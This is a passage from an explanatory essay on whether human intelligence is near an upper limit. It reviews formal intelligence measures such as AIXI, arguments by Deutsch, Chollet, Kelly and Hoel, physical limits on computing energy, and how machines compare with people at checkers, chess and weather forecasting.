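Someone who wants to know how close people are to the top needs a scale. The best-known formal one comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected experts' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed this as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

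- **Υ(π)** is the intelligence of π.
- **π** is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses an action on the basis of what has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
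- **K(μ)** is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit.

The weights favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter consider it intelligent to prefer simple explanations. For example, if an IQ test includes the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10. An answer of 58 would be marked wrong, even though a complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

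Suppose there were only three environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that earned the full reward in the most complex one and nothing elsewhere would score 0.125. A generalist that earned 60 per cent of the reward in all three would score 0.525. This is why Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion, would score very low.

No agent can score more than 1 on this scale, because neither the reward in each environment nor the sum of all the weights can exceed 1. Legg and Hutter call the agent with the highest possible score AIXI. At each step it considers every environment that fits what it has seen, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the greatest expected future reward.

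Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K(μ), the length of the shortest program that describes an environment μ, for every environment. Finding that shortest program would require knowing which shorter programs eventually stop, which is Turing's halting problem. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that finite computation cannot even approximate AIXI in general. Finite computation can approximate an agent whose expected reward is within any chosen margin of AIXI's, but the calculation may take an extremely long time to settle on an answer.

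Scores on the scale also depend on the reference machine, which is roughly the programming language used to measure K. A language with a built-in command for chess would make chess a very simple environment, and Deep Blue would look much more intelligent. Switching languages changes the length of every program by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program in one language can include a translator for the other. But a difference of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

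Legg and Hutter expected the choice of reference machine to matter little for highly intelligent machines, provided the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, found that without such a restriction there is no limit to how much the choice can matter. They describe a reference machine that gives great weight to one peculiar world, where everything is normal while the agent follows a certain routine but any departure brings zero reward for ever. An AIXI based on this machine sticks to the routine as long as it expects a tolerable reward, so it never discovers that the penalty isn't real. If the routine is foolish, this AIXI scores close to the minimum on an ordinary Legg–Hutter scale, even though the same routine scores close to the maximum on the scale based on the peculiar reference machine.

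This construction is deliberately perverse, and a sensible choice of machine would avoid it. But nobody has found a principled way to identify the natural machine, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also notes that a bad choice can permanently prevent AIXI from acting optimally. The claim that people are at 90 per cent of the maximum would therefore mean little until someone specified the machine.

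Nobody has measured where people stand on any version of the scale. Legg and Hutter say it is hard to know, because much of the human brain specialises in handling information from our senses. Hutter later asked whether we might already be close to the top, and wrote, "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out either." A high score also isn't quite what most people want from a machine. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that agents that start with knowledge of Earth do better here than AIXI, which would be a dangerous driver. A measure of general intelligence can have an upper bound, as this scale does, but that is no reason to think we are near it.

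### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that any other being could. He bases this partly on an analogy with computers. The simplest machines can do only one job, but a computer that can run any program can calculate anything that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks our ancestors crossed a similar threshold when they became able to invent and criticise explanations, and that there is no higher one. In his view, an AI could also be a universal explainer, but it could surpass us only in speed and memory.

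Hutter writes that if intelligence has an upper bound, minds that reach it can differ only in their speed and the information available to them. If humans are not far below that bound, they could record a society of such machines, play it back in slow motion and follow what was going on. But he thinks humans probably are far below it.

A person who can run any program may still not understand it. Someone with pen and paper could carry out every step of a machine's reasoning without knowing what it was about, much like the man in Searle's Chinese room. Deutsch would answer that explanations come in layers, which a person can learn one at a time. Students learn quantum mechanics this way, but it doesn't follow that every explanation breaks down into pieces small enough for a human mind. A theory might depend on ten thousand facts that only make sense together. Notes and computers help, but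 a person using them may be able to check each part without ever grasping the whole.

Even if Deutsch is right, speed and memory could be enough for superintelligence. Bostrom's speed superintelligence needs only speed. Memory also helps because many discoveries connect ideas from separate fields. Someone who has mastered ten fields can look for connections between 45 pairs of them, while a machine that had mastered a thousand could look at 499,500 pairs. A system with both advantages would meet the usual definition of superintelligence by greatly exceeding the best human performance in most intellectual tasks. *AGI Safety Literature Review* adds that a large difference in speed would by itself make such a system very hard for people to control.

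There are also limits to how much speed can help. Hutter points out that if a mind and its surroundings speed up equally, the mind's decisions don't improve. If only the mind speeds up, it can think longer about each observation, which should help, but there may be only so much to learn from a fixed amount of information.

Deutsch could also reply that people will add speed and memory to themselves. Hutter doubts that this would let us keep up with machines for long. A brain can take in only so much information, so in a person joined to a computer, the computer would do a growing share of the thinking until the biological part hardly mattered.

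### Chollet's efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that self-improvement won't produce an explosion of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence*, his 2019 paper, defines intelligence as a system's efficiency at acquiring new skills. Roughly, he measures this by comparing the skill a system reaches on unfamiliar tasks with the knowledge it started with and the practice it needed. By this standard, a person who plays a new game well after ten rounds is more intelligent than a program that needs ten million.

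This kind of efficiency can have an upper limit. Suppose one player thinks of a whole number from 1 to 1,000 and another has to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. No strategy can guarantee success in fewer than ten questions, because nine allow only 512 different sets of answers. A person can guarantee success in ten by halving the range each time, so no superintelligence could guarantee a better result.

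In later remarks, Chollet applied this idea to people. He described intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound, and compared increasing it to making a ball rounder, where there isn't much left to improve once the ball is nearly round. He thinks the most intelligent people are already fairly close to the bound, though he accepts that machines will have other advantages, such as faster processing and better memory.

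The optimum for guessing a number is easy to work out, but nobody has worked it out for learning chemistry or running a company, so we don't know how close humans are to it. We do learn from far fewer examples than today's AI systems. But that is partly because evolution has prepared our brains for the world we live in, and Chollet's measure is supposed to discount that advantage.

A limit on efficiency also need not limit performance. Physics restricts how efficiently an engine can turn heat into motion, but engineers can get more power by building a bigger engine and burning more fuel. Legg and Hutter leave efficiency out of their definition of intelligence for a similar reason. They would count a machine as intelligent even if it looked up all its answers in an impossibly large table, as long as it succeeded in enough environments. Chollet's measure is probably the better guide to how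 a system will cope with something new, but Legg and Hutter's is closer to what matters for superintelligence, because a machine that needed a thousand times as much practice as a person could still end up far more capable. If Chollet is right that people are near the optimum, machines can surpass us, but only by using more data, memory and compute.

### Kelly and Hoel on trade-offs

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, denies that intelligence is a single quantity. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he notes that a squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of acorns but is dim in other ways. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He thinks we will build many kinds of minds that differ from ours, none better than us at everything.

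Kelly also argues that every ability must be finite, since temperature, speed and every other physical quantity seem to be, and asks why people couldn't already be at the maximum. This fits awkwardly with his first argument, because if intelligence has no single scale, it has no single maximum for us to have reached. The question makes sense only for one ability at a time, and he says that calculators and search engines are far beyond us in arithmetic and memory.

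Superintelligence doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity, though Kelly is probably right that it isn't one. An athlete who beats a rival in all ten events of a decathlon is the better athlete however the judges weight the events. Similarly, a machine that outdid the best people at nearly every intellectual task would be superintelligent, even if some animals were still better at particular tasks, such as squirrels at finding acorns.

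His other main objection is about how useful greater intelligence would be. He coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. No amount of thought about existing research will cure cancer, he says, because biologists also need experiments, and living cells take time to respond. This is a good reason to doubt promises of overnight cures. But researchers have to choose which experiments to run and interpret the results, so better thinking could still save years of work.

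The neuroscientist Erik Hoel developed Kelly's point about trade-offs in a 2017 essay, which he later updated for his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He draws on the no-free-lunch theorems, in which David Wolpert and William Macready proved that an algorithm that does better than average on some problems must do correspondingly worse on others.

For example, a program might be given the first two bits of a three-bit string and have to guess the third. There are eight possible strings, from 000 to 111, and each opening pair begins one string that ends in 0 and one that ends in 1. Every rule the program could follow therefore does equally well, giving the correct third bit for exactly four of the eight strings.

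This holds only because all eight strings count equally. Suppose 000 and 111 each turn up 45 per cent of the time, and the other six share the remaining 10 per cent. A program that always repeats the second bit is then right about 93 per cent of the time, and one that always does the opposite is right about 7 per cent of the time. The theorems average over all possible problems, most of which have no pattern at all. A learner can therefore do better than its rivals on nearly all real-world problems, as long as it does worse on random ones that never come up. Legg and Hutter give a similar reply to critics who say the theorems rule out universal intelligence, pointing out that their formula gives simple environments more weight.

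Hoel knows the theorems have this limitation and prefers a looser principle that he thinks also applies to evolution and engineering. No organism could withstand heat better than the bacteria around deep-sea vents while also hunting better than a pack of orcas. In the same way, he argues, no single brain or network could play perfect Go, tell a funny story, bluff at poker and factor enormous numbers, and a generalist would lose to specialists at each task. He also cites research in which no simple program did well across a range of computer games.

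A reader of the essay replied that there may well be a point beyond which every gain involves a trade-off, but that people could be a long way from it. People are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, so general improvement must have been possible at least up to our level. The reader added that the speed of light limits every vehicle, yet machines can travel extremely fast by human standards.

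*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post by Kaura, makes a fuller reply to Kelly and Hoel. Kaura points out that people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, whereas strict trade-offs should produce the opposite pattern. This is some evidence against strict trade-offs, though good health could improve many abilities at once and hide the trade-offs between them. Kaura also argues that human minds make sacrifices that a machine needn't, such as those that keep us on good terms with our neighbours. A machine could also change its settings to be more inventive or more careful as each task requires, which people can do only slightly.

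A general system can also use specialised ones, passing a large number to a factoring program and a Go position to a Go program, just as a person uses a calculator. Hoel also sets the bar very high by asking for a system that performs all functions perfectly. In his update he acknowledges that single systems now do well at many different tasks, and he expects to see human-level AI in his lifetime. He still thinks superintelligence is impossible. For both views to hold, his principle would have to start limiting AI at almost exactly the human level, and he gives no reason why it would.

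### Small gains near a ceiling

Arle's "Asymptotic Intelligence Thesis" (2025) treats intelligence as a curve that flattens as it approaches a limit, with people already on the flatter part. Each further improvement would then be smaller than the last. The curves for many individual tasks have this shape because accuracy can't rise above 100 per cent, but how flat a curve looks depends on the measure plotted.

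Hutter shows how the choice of scale matters with an imaginary chess program whose skill, I, rises steadily from 0 towards a perfect 1. If we measure skill by 1/(1 − I) instead, scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000, and the same program appears to improve without limit. He finds the original scale more natural for chess. The second scale is often more informative for long tasks. Ord compares the percentage of answers a system gets right with the average time between its failures. As the percentage approaches 100, the time between failures grows without limit.

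Suppose a task has a hundred steps, every step has to go right, and mistakes are independent of each other. The chance of finishing is then the success rate per step multiplied by itself a hundred times:

| Success per step | Average steps per failure | Chance of completing 100 steps | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 50 | 13% | about 34 steps |
| 99% | 100 | 37% | about 69 steps |
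| 99.9% | 1,000 | 90% | about 693 steps |

On a test of single steps, the best and worst of these systems differ by less than two percentage points, and both look close to the ceiling. On the whole job, however, the best will nearly always succeed and the worst will nearly always fail. If people got 98 per cent of the steps right in some long piece of research, a machine that got 99.9 per cent right could do work that hardly any of them could complete alone.

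The difference is smaller if the systems can correct their own mistakes. If both caught and repaired nine errors in ten, their chances of finishing would rise to 82 and 99 per cent. People check their own work and each other's, which is how teams with quite fallible members build aircraft. In a one-step task, the gain from 98 to 99.9 per cent might not be worth paying for.

Competition can also magnify the effects of small differences. Hutter suggests that among agents close to the maximum, a tiny advantage might decide which survives or gains power, as a fraction of a second can decide a race. He admits the analogy is weak. A hospital, for instance, doesn't have to beat another hospital to cure its patients.

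The same arithmetic should also make people cautious about impressive figures. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. Ord notes that this behaves rather like the time between failures. Even an infinite time horizon would only mean that the system never failed at the kinds of task in the test. Such a system might still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems.

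## How far computers are from physical limits

A superintelligence would have to run on a physical device. If physics stopped such devices from computing much better than a brain, hardware would impose a limit near the human level, even if intelligence itself had no limit there. Physics does limit computers, so the dispute is about how far away those limits are.

### The Landauer limit

The best-known limit concerns energy. In 1961, the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must give off some heat whenever it erases a bit, which means resetting it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states become one. Physics doesn't let the lost information disappear, so it ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules. The least energy this can cost is

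E = kT ln 2 = (1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature in kelvin, here roughly room temperature. A joule is about the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, and it would pay for 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

The limit applies only to steps that lose information. Swapping 0 for 1 and 1 for 0 loses none, because a second swap restores the original. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any calculation using only reversible steps, and so in principle without giving off heat (Lloyd, 2000, *Ultimate physical limits to computation*). Engineers have built reversible circuits that waste less energy than ordinary ones, but they must switch gradually to do so. The chips that run today's AI are all irreversible.

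### A chip, a brain and the limit

Nvidia's H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts, so each operation costs 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules.

The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody knows how much computing it does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and estimated how much computing a machine would need to do to perform the same tasks. He starts with the 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each receives 0.1 to 1 signals a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵. One operation per signal may be enough, but he allows up to 100 to cover learning and other complications, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Working out when each of the 10¹¹ neurons fires takes a similar amount, from 100 operations a second per neuron for a very simple model to a million for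 a detailed one.

The Landauer limit for an operation also depends on how many bits it erases. Adding two 8-bit numbers and keeping only an 8-bit answer erases eight bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) rounds this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps, so twenty seems reasonable for 16-bit numbers. At 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, the minimum is then 5.8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per operation.

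| | Operations per second | Power | Joules per operation | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10¹⁵ | 700 W | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 12 million |
| Brain, low estimate | 10¹³ | 20 W | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 34 million |
| Brain, middle estimate | 10¹⁵ | 20 W | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 340,000 |
| Brain, high estimate | 10¹⁷ | 20 W | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3,400 |
| Landauer limit | | | 5.8 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1 |

Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not to be enough to match the brain. At that figure, the brain is about 35 times as efficient as the chip. At the low end of his range, the chip is about three times as efficient as the brain, and at the high end the brain is 3,500 times as efficient.

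Newer chips don't change this much. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the two generations after the H100 at 10¹² to 10¹³ useful operations per joule, compared with the H100's peak of 1.4 × 10¹². It estimates that the brain is roughly 30 to 3,000 times more efficient, but it uses only the upper half of Carlsmith's range. *More than MACs* (2025) counts each signal at a synapse as one operation, which gives the brain 3.5 × 10¹² to 3.5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in its survey fall below that range, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers reach the bottom of it.

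The chip's figures also leave out cooling, networking and the idle capacity that Fu describes. With these included, each useful operation in a training run can use about ten times as much energy. The brain's 20 watts, by contrast, includes the energy that keeps its cells alive.

The brain could be doing more computation than Carlsmith's range allows. One very detailed model of a neuron, scaled up to the whole brain, needs about 10²¹ operations a second. But at twenty erasures per operation, 20 watts would be enough for only 3.4 × 10²⁰. If a computer needed 10²¹ to match the brain, the brain would have to be using some physical process that takes a great deal of ordinary arithmetic to imitate. Carlsmith thinks there is less than a 10 per cent chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ operations a second.

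*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) claims that the brain spends only 1.26 times the Landauer minimum on computing and communication. That figure relies on an estimate of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, about sixty times the top of Carlsmith's range, and on erasing 128 bits per operation. Synapses are far less precise than 128 bits. At Carlsmith's middle estimate and twenty bit erasures per operation, the Landauer minimum is about 60 millionths of a watt.

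### What better chips could do

Nobody expects ordinary chips to get all the way to the Landauer limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how close they could get with CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors. They divided the energy of an operation between switching transistors and charging wires:

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

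- **Q** is the heat given off each time a transistor switches. It has to be one or two orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the Landauer limit, or random noise would flip the bits.
- **N** is the number of transistors that switch in each operation, and of the wires they charge. Even a very economical 4-bit multiplier needs about 30, and a practical one may need 3,000.
- **C** is the capacitance of a metre of wire, which determines how much charge it takes. It has hardly changed in fifteen years.
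- **L** is the average length of wire, which could fall to between 12.5 and 190 nanometres.
- **V** is the voltage, which could fall to between 0.1 and 0.6 volts.

They sampled at random from such ranges and got a limit of about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers. They assume that the energy needed grows with the square of the number's length, so the limit for 16-bit numbers is 2.9 × 10¹⁴, or 207 times what the H100 achieves. The uncertainty is about a factor of five either way, so the remaining gain could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. Efficiency has been doubling about every 2.7 years. At that rate a 207-fold gain would take 21 years, much longer than Dettmers expects scaling to last.

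This estimate is probably optimistic, because it mainly covers the wires inside the arithmetic unit. Ho and colleagues report that reading one bit from main memory takes about 5 trillionths of a joule. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes more than 500 times as much energy as the arithmetic done with it. A chip that kept its data in separate memory would gain much less than 207-fold unless it also used each number many more times.

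If engineers achieved the full gain, chips would be about six times as efficient as the brain at Carlsmith's middle estimate, but only one-seventeenth as efficient at his high estimate. We don't know whether present chip technology can overtake the brain in efficiency, mainly because we don't know how much computing the brain does.

Forethought looks further ahead and includes other sources of growth, in what it calls a rough research note. It expects about two more orders of magnitude of improvement from present chip technology, and about six in total if chips approached the Landauer limit. Making more chips could add another five orders of magnitude. AI uses only 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, so its share could grow a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000 times.

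Forethought's largest and least certain figure is for better software, which it thinks could bring a gain of twelve orders of magnitude. It estimates that a person learns everything they know with about 10²⁴ operations, while a future language model might need 10²⁹, which is five orders of magnitude more. It adds another four to ten because people learn from poor data and evolution was unlikely to find the best possible algorithm. But the 10²⁴ figure leaves out the evolution that prepared the brain to learn. The hardware figures are more certain. A 200-fold gain in chips and a hundredfold increase in AI's share of today's electricity would together provide 20,000 times as much computing.

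Lloyd's limits are far beyond all of these. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for any physical system to change from one distinct state to another, and this time is shorter for systems with more energy. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is a very small constant of nature. A one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" that turned all its mass into energy could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. If it occupied one litre, it could store about 10³¹ bits.

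Lloyd's computer would also be as hot as a nuclear explosion. He calculates that removing its errors alone would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the total output of the Sun. He also considers a cooler machine that stores one bit in each atomic nucleus of ordinary matter and could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. But reading even 10²³ bits one after another, at a trillion a second, would take over 3,000 years.

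Both figures are at least 10²⁵ times Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain, so there is no fundamental limit on computing speed anywhere near the human level, though most sceptics never claimed there was one. Someone could accept all of Lloyd's physics and still expect engineers to stop at a 200-fold improvement, because nobody knows how to build his machines.

### Cannell and the efficient brain

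The most detailed argument for a nearby limit is *Brain Efficiency*, which Jacob Cannell published on LessWrong in 2022. Cannell argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best energy efficiency possible for a device of its size. If so, AI would match the brain only after using up most of the possible improvements in hardware, and a human-level system could gain little more by designing better chips.

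He gives three main reasons why the simple Landauer figure is too low:

- A bit that costs only kT ln 2 is too vulnerable to noise to be useful, and a reliable one takes about fifty times as much.
- Brains and chips are mostly wiring, and he treats a wire as a row of tiny segments that each lose energy when a bit passes through.
- A synapse does something like multiplication using a varying quantity of charged particles. For 8-bit precision it needs about 100,000 of them, so it has to use far more energy than a simple switch.

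He estimates that the brain's wiring needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt, and its synapses about the same. The total is not far below the roughly 10 watts he thinks the brain uses.

A reply on the same forum, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputes all three. A reliable bit needs a large store of energy, but a device can recover most of it and only has to lose kT ln 2. Moving information requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. A machine also doesn't have to multiply the way a synapse does, and the minimum energy for digital multiplication is nearly 20,000 times lower than Cannell's figure.

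*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* collects further objections from a prize contest for checking the argument. Steven Byrnes argued that the voltage along a short wire on a chip rises everywhere at almost the same time, so the wire isn't passing a bit from segment to segment. Another winner, spxtr, checked Cannell's theory of wires against a real cable. A hundred metres of thick coaxial cable carrying a one-watt signal loses about 0.9 watts as heat and could in theory carry 160 billion bits a second. That works out at about 0.06 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule) per bit per millimetre, compared with Cannell's supposed minimum of about 10. The cable is too thick to fit on a chip, but a physical minimum has to hold for thick cables too.

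Cannell replied that he had always meant conventional, irreversible computers, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, became "much more skeptical" but still thought many of the design trade-offs he described were sensible. This seems fair, since Cannell's physical minimum doesn't hold up but his practical claim about chips is more plausible. Cannell thought the graphics chips of 2021 were within one or two orders of magnitude of their limits, and Ho and colleagues' figure of 207 for the H100 is only slightly above that range. Ege Erdil, one of those colleagues, also won a prize in the contest for pressing Cannell on the key disagreements.

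Even a brain as efficient as possible for its size would be a poor guide to what a machine can do with a power station to run it and a river to cool it.

### Speed, capacity and energy

Mike Smith, who writes SelfAwarePatterns, suggested there that brain-like hardware might have to be slow. He suspects human minds are at a "sweet spot" between speed, capacity and efficiency, and doubts that any machine could improve on that combination by several orders of magnitude. But he notes that designers could mix fast components with efficient ones.

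Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, a million times more slowly than a typical chip's clock. Cannell argues that a machine as efficient as the brain would use about 10 watts at the brain's speed, and that its power use would rise in proportion to its speed. It would need 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times faster and 10 megawatts to run a million times faster. In a device the size of a brain, 10 megawatts would produce temperatures well above that of the Sun's surface.

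But if power rises only in proportion to speed, each thought uses the same energy however fast the machine runs. Ten kilowatts costs about a dollar an hour at American industrial prices, and in that hour the machine would do a thousand hours' worth of human thinking. Real chips need higher voltages to run faster, so their energy per operation does rise with speed. That makes very high speeds expensive, but it doesn't limit machines to human speed.

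Memory capacity is a more serious constraint on today's hardware. Cannell estimates that each synapse stores about five bits. Storing all the brain's synapses would take 60 to 600 trillion bytes, the memory of roughly 800 to 8,000 H100s. The brain stores this information where it uses it, whereas Cannell calculates that a chip would use about 3,000 joules each time it read a brain-sized network from memory three centimetres away. A hundred reads a second would take 300 kilowatts. Developers can spread this energy use across many copies of the network by running them at once, as they already do with language models. The trade-off Smith describes therefore favours many copies over one very fast mind, unless engineers can put memory and arithmetic in the same place.

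Spreading a machine out makes it easier to cool, but its signals have to travel further. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so crossing 10 centimetres of brain takes about a millisecond, and many fibres are much slower. Light in an optical fibre covers a kilometre in about 5 microseconds. A signal could cross a kilometre-wide data centre in about 1/200 of the time the fastest nerve signal takes to cross a brain, and a machine could be about 200 kilometres wide before its delay reached a millisecond.

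Distance prevents a large machine from using the full speed of its chips on some kinds of work. An H100's clock ticks about 9,000 times in 5 microseconds, so a calculation that needed an answer from the far side of the building at each step would spend nearly all its time waiting. Network equipment adds further delay. A machine that size might be a few hundred times faster than a brain at work that constantly involves the whole machine, and much faster still at work that fits on a single chip.

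### Buying more power

A builder who can buy more power doesn't need to match the brain's efficiency. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000, so in 2023 the chip cost about ten times as much as its power. Even if a computer needed 10²¹ operations a second to match a brain, a million H100s could supply them at peak speed using 700 megawatts. This would be a very expensive way to imitate one person, but a large power station could supply the electricity. If chips became 207 times more efficient, the same computation would need only 3.4 megawatts.

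Efficiency matters more for how many such machines could run. A contributor to *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a LessWrong discussion, puts the world's power production at under 5 terawatts, which is about right for electricity but not for all energy. This would run 250 million human-level systems at 20 kilowatts each, while eight billion human brains use only 0.16 terawatts. A limit on efficiency could therefore keep machines from outnumbering people but still allow someone to build a superintelligence. Efficient hardware isn't enough to build one. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* argued that algorithms as capable as the brain's have to come first.

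Researchers could narrow the dispute by giving people and today's machines the same tasks and measuring the energy each uses per successful result. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) points out that such comparisons mean little unless everyone agrees what to include. The total for a machine could cover cooling and training as well as the chip, and the total for a person could cover the rest of the body and a share of their upbringing as well as the brain.

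Neuroscientists could reduce the uncertainty about how much computation it takes to match the brain by finding the simplest simulation of a piece of brain tissue that still performs the tissue's function. If very simple model neurons were enough, the lower half of Carlsmith's range would look right, and chips would be close to the brain's efficiency or already past it. Running one AI model at several clock speeds and measuring the energy per task would show how much more energy higher speeds require.

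The limit of chip technology is harder to measure in advance, but Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that operations per joule should level off near 3 × 10¹⁴ for 16-bit numbers. According to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Nvidia's Rubin chips are not always more efficient than the Blackwell chips they succeed, because the power each chip draws has roughly doubled. One disappointing generation is weak evidence of a limit, especially since chips would still be about 100 times less efficient than the estimated limit allows. Several in a row would suggest that engineering difficulties had stopped progress well before chips reached physical limits.

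## How much better than people machines get where performance can be measured

Physics allows machines to compute far more than a brain does, but the extra computing would achieve little if the best people already perform about as well as anything could. Machines now compete with experts at several tasks, so researchers can check whether their scores level off near the human level. The results are easiest to interpret where mathematicians know what perfect performance is, as they do for some board games.

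### Board games

In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that neither side can force a win at checkers, the version of draughts played on an 8 by 8 board. A program that follows their solution never loses, so no future machine can get better results against a perfect opponent. The best human player, Marion Tinsley, was already close to that standard. He lost fewer than ten games in about forty years, from the 1950s to the early 1990s, so even a superintelligence would have drawn most of its games against him.

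Nobody has solved chess, but the gap between machines and people is much wider. The Elo system turns a difference in ratings, D, into an expected score:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Magnus Carlsen's highest chess rating is 2882, and the best engines are about 700 points above that on computer rating lists. A 700-point lead gives an expected score of 98 per cent. The comparison is rough because engines and people rarely play each other and their ratings come from separate pools.

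Chess engines may also be close to perfect play. The best engines nearly always draw each other from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers make them start from lopsided openings. Most experts believe chess is a draw with perfect play. If so, a perfect player could win only the few games in which an engine makes a losing mistake. A perfect player that scored 52 per cent against an engine would be rated only 14 points above it.

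Draws are not conclusive, though, because two engines built in similar ways may overlook the same winning moves. A Go program far stronger than any professional had a similar weakness. In 2023, the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against it, using a tactic that researchers had found by training another program to beat it.

Some differences in skill also appear only in positions other than the normal starting one. Programmers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, and in one of them the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate. No person could find that sequence unaided. Versions of the engine Leela have beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight. The best human players were therefore far below the best possible play, although for a long time nobody could play well enough to prove it.

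### Weather

Both chess players can see the whole board, but nobody can measure the whole atmosphere. It is also chaotic, which means that small errors in measuring its present state grow exponentially. If the initial error is e₀ and errors double every d days, the error after t days is

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/d)

A forecast stops being useful when its error reaches some level e_max, so its range is

T = d × log₂(e_max / e₀)

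If forecast errors double every d days, measuring the initial state of the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast range by d × log₂(1,000), or about 10d, days. With a doubling time of 1.5 days, that is about 15 days, and another thousandfold improvement adds only 15 more. Raye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, points out that quantum uncertainty would eventually stop measurements from improving. Once a forecaster has an accurate model of the atmosphere, more intelligence cannot replace missing measurements.

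The meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed a stricter limit in 1969. In the formula above, better instruments always extend the forecast. Lorenz argued that errors in small features of the weather, such as gusts, grow faster than errors in large ones, and then spread to larger features. Suppose errors take five days to spread to the largest weather systems from systems half that size, and that each earlier step takes 0.63 times as long as the one after it, as a standard theory of turbulence implies. The total time is then

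5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

The six largest steps take up 12.7 of those days, and the infinitely many smaller ones add about 20 hours in total, so even instruments that tracked every gust would hardly extend the forecast.

The familiar two-week limit on weather forecasting is slightly older than Lorenz's paper. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model. More recent simulations put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 in the tropics.

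Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind neural network that learned to forecast from past weather. They started it from the recorded state of the atmosphere on a given day and compared its forecast with the weather that followed. They calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, adjusted all the numbers slightly, and repeated the process many times. Nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because the method uses the later weather to choose the starting state. But if Lorenz was right, no starting state should give a good forecast much beyond two weeks.

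Tuning the starting states given to GraphCast, a weather-forecasting network, reduced its error at ten days by an average of 86 per cent across 732 starting times in 2020. For a smaller set of 61 starting times, run with more precise arithmetic, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days. However, much of the tuning compensated for GraphCast's mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same tuned states to Pangu-Weather, a different network, the error four days ahead fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast.

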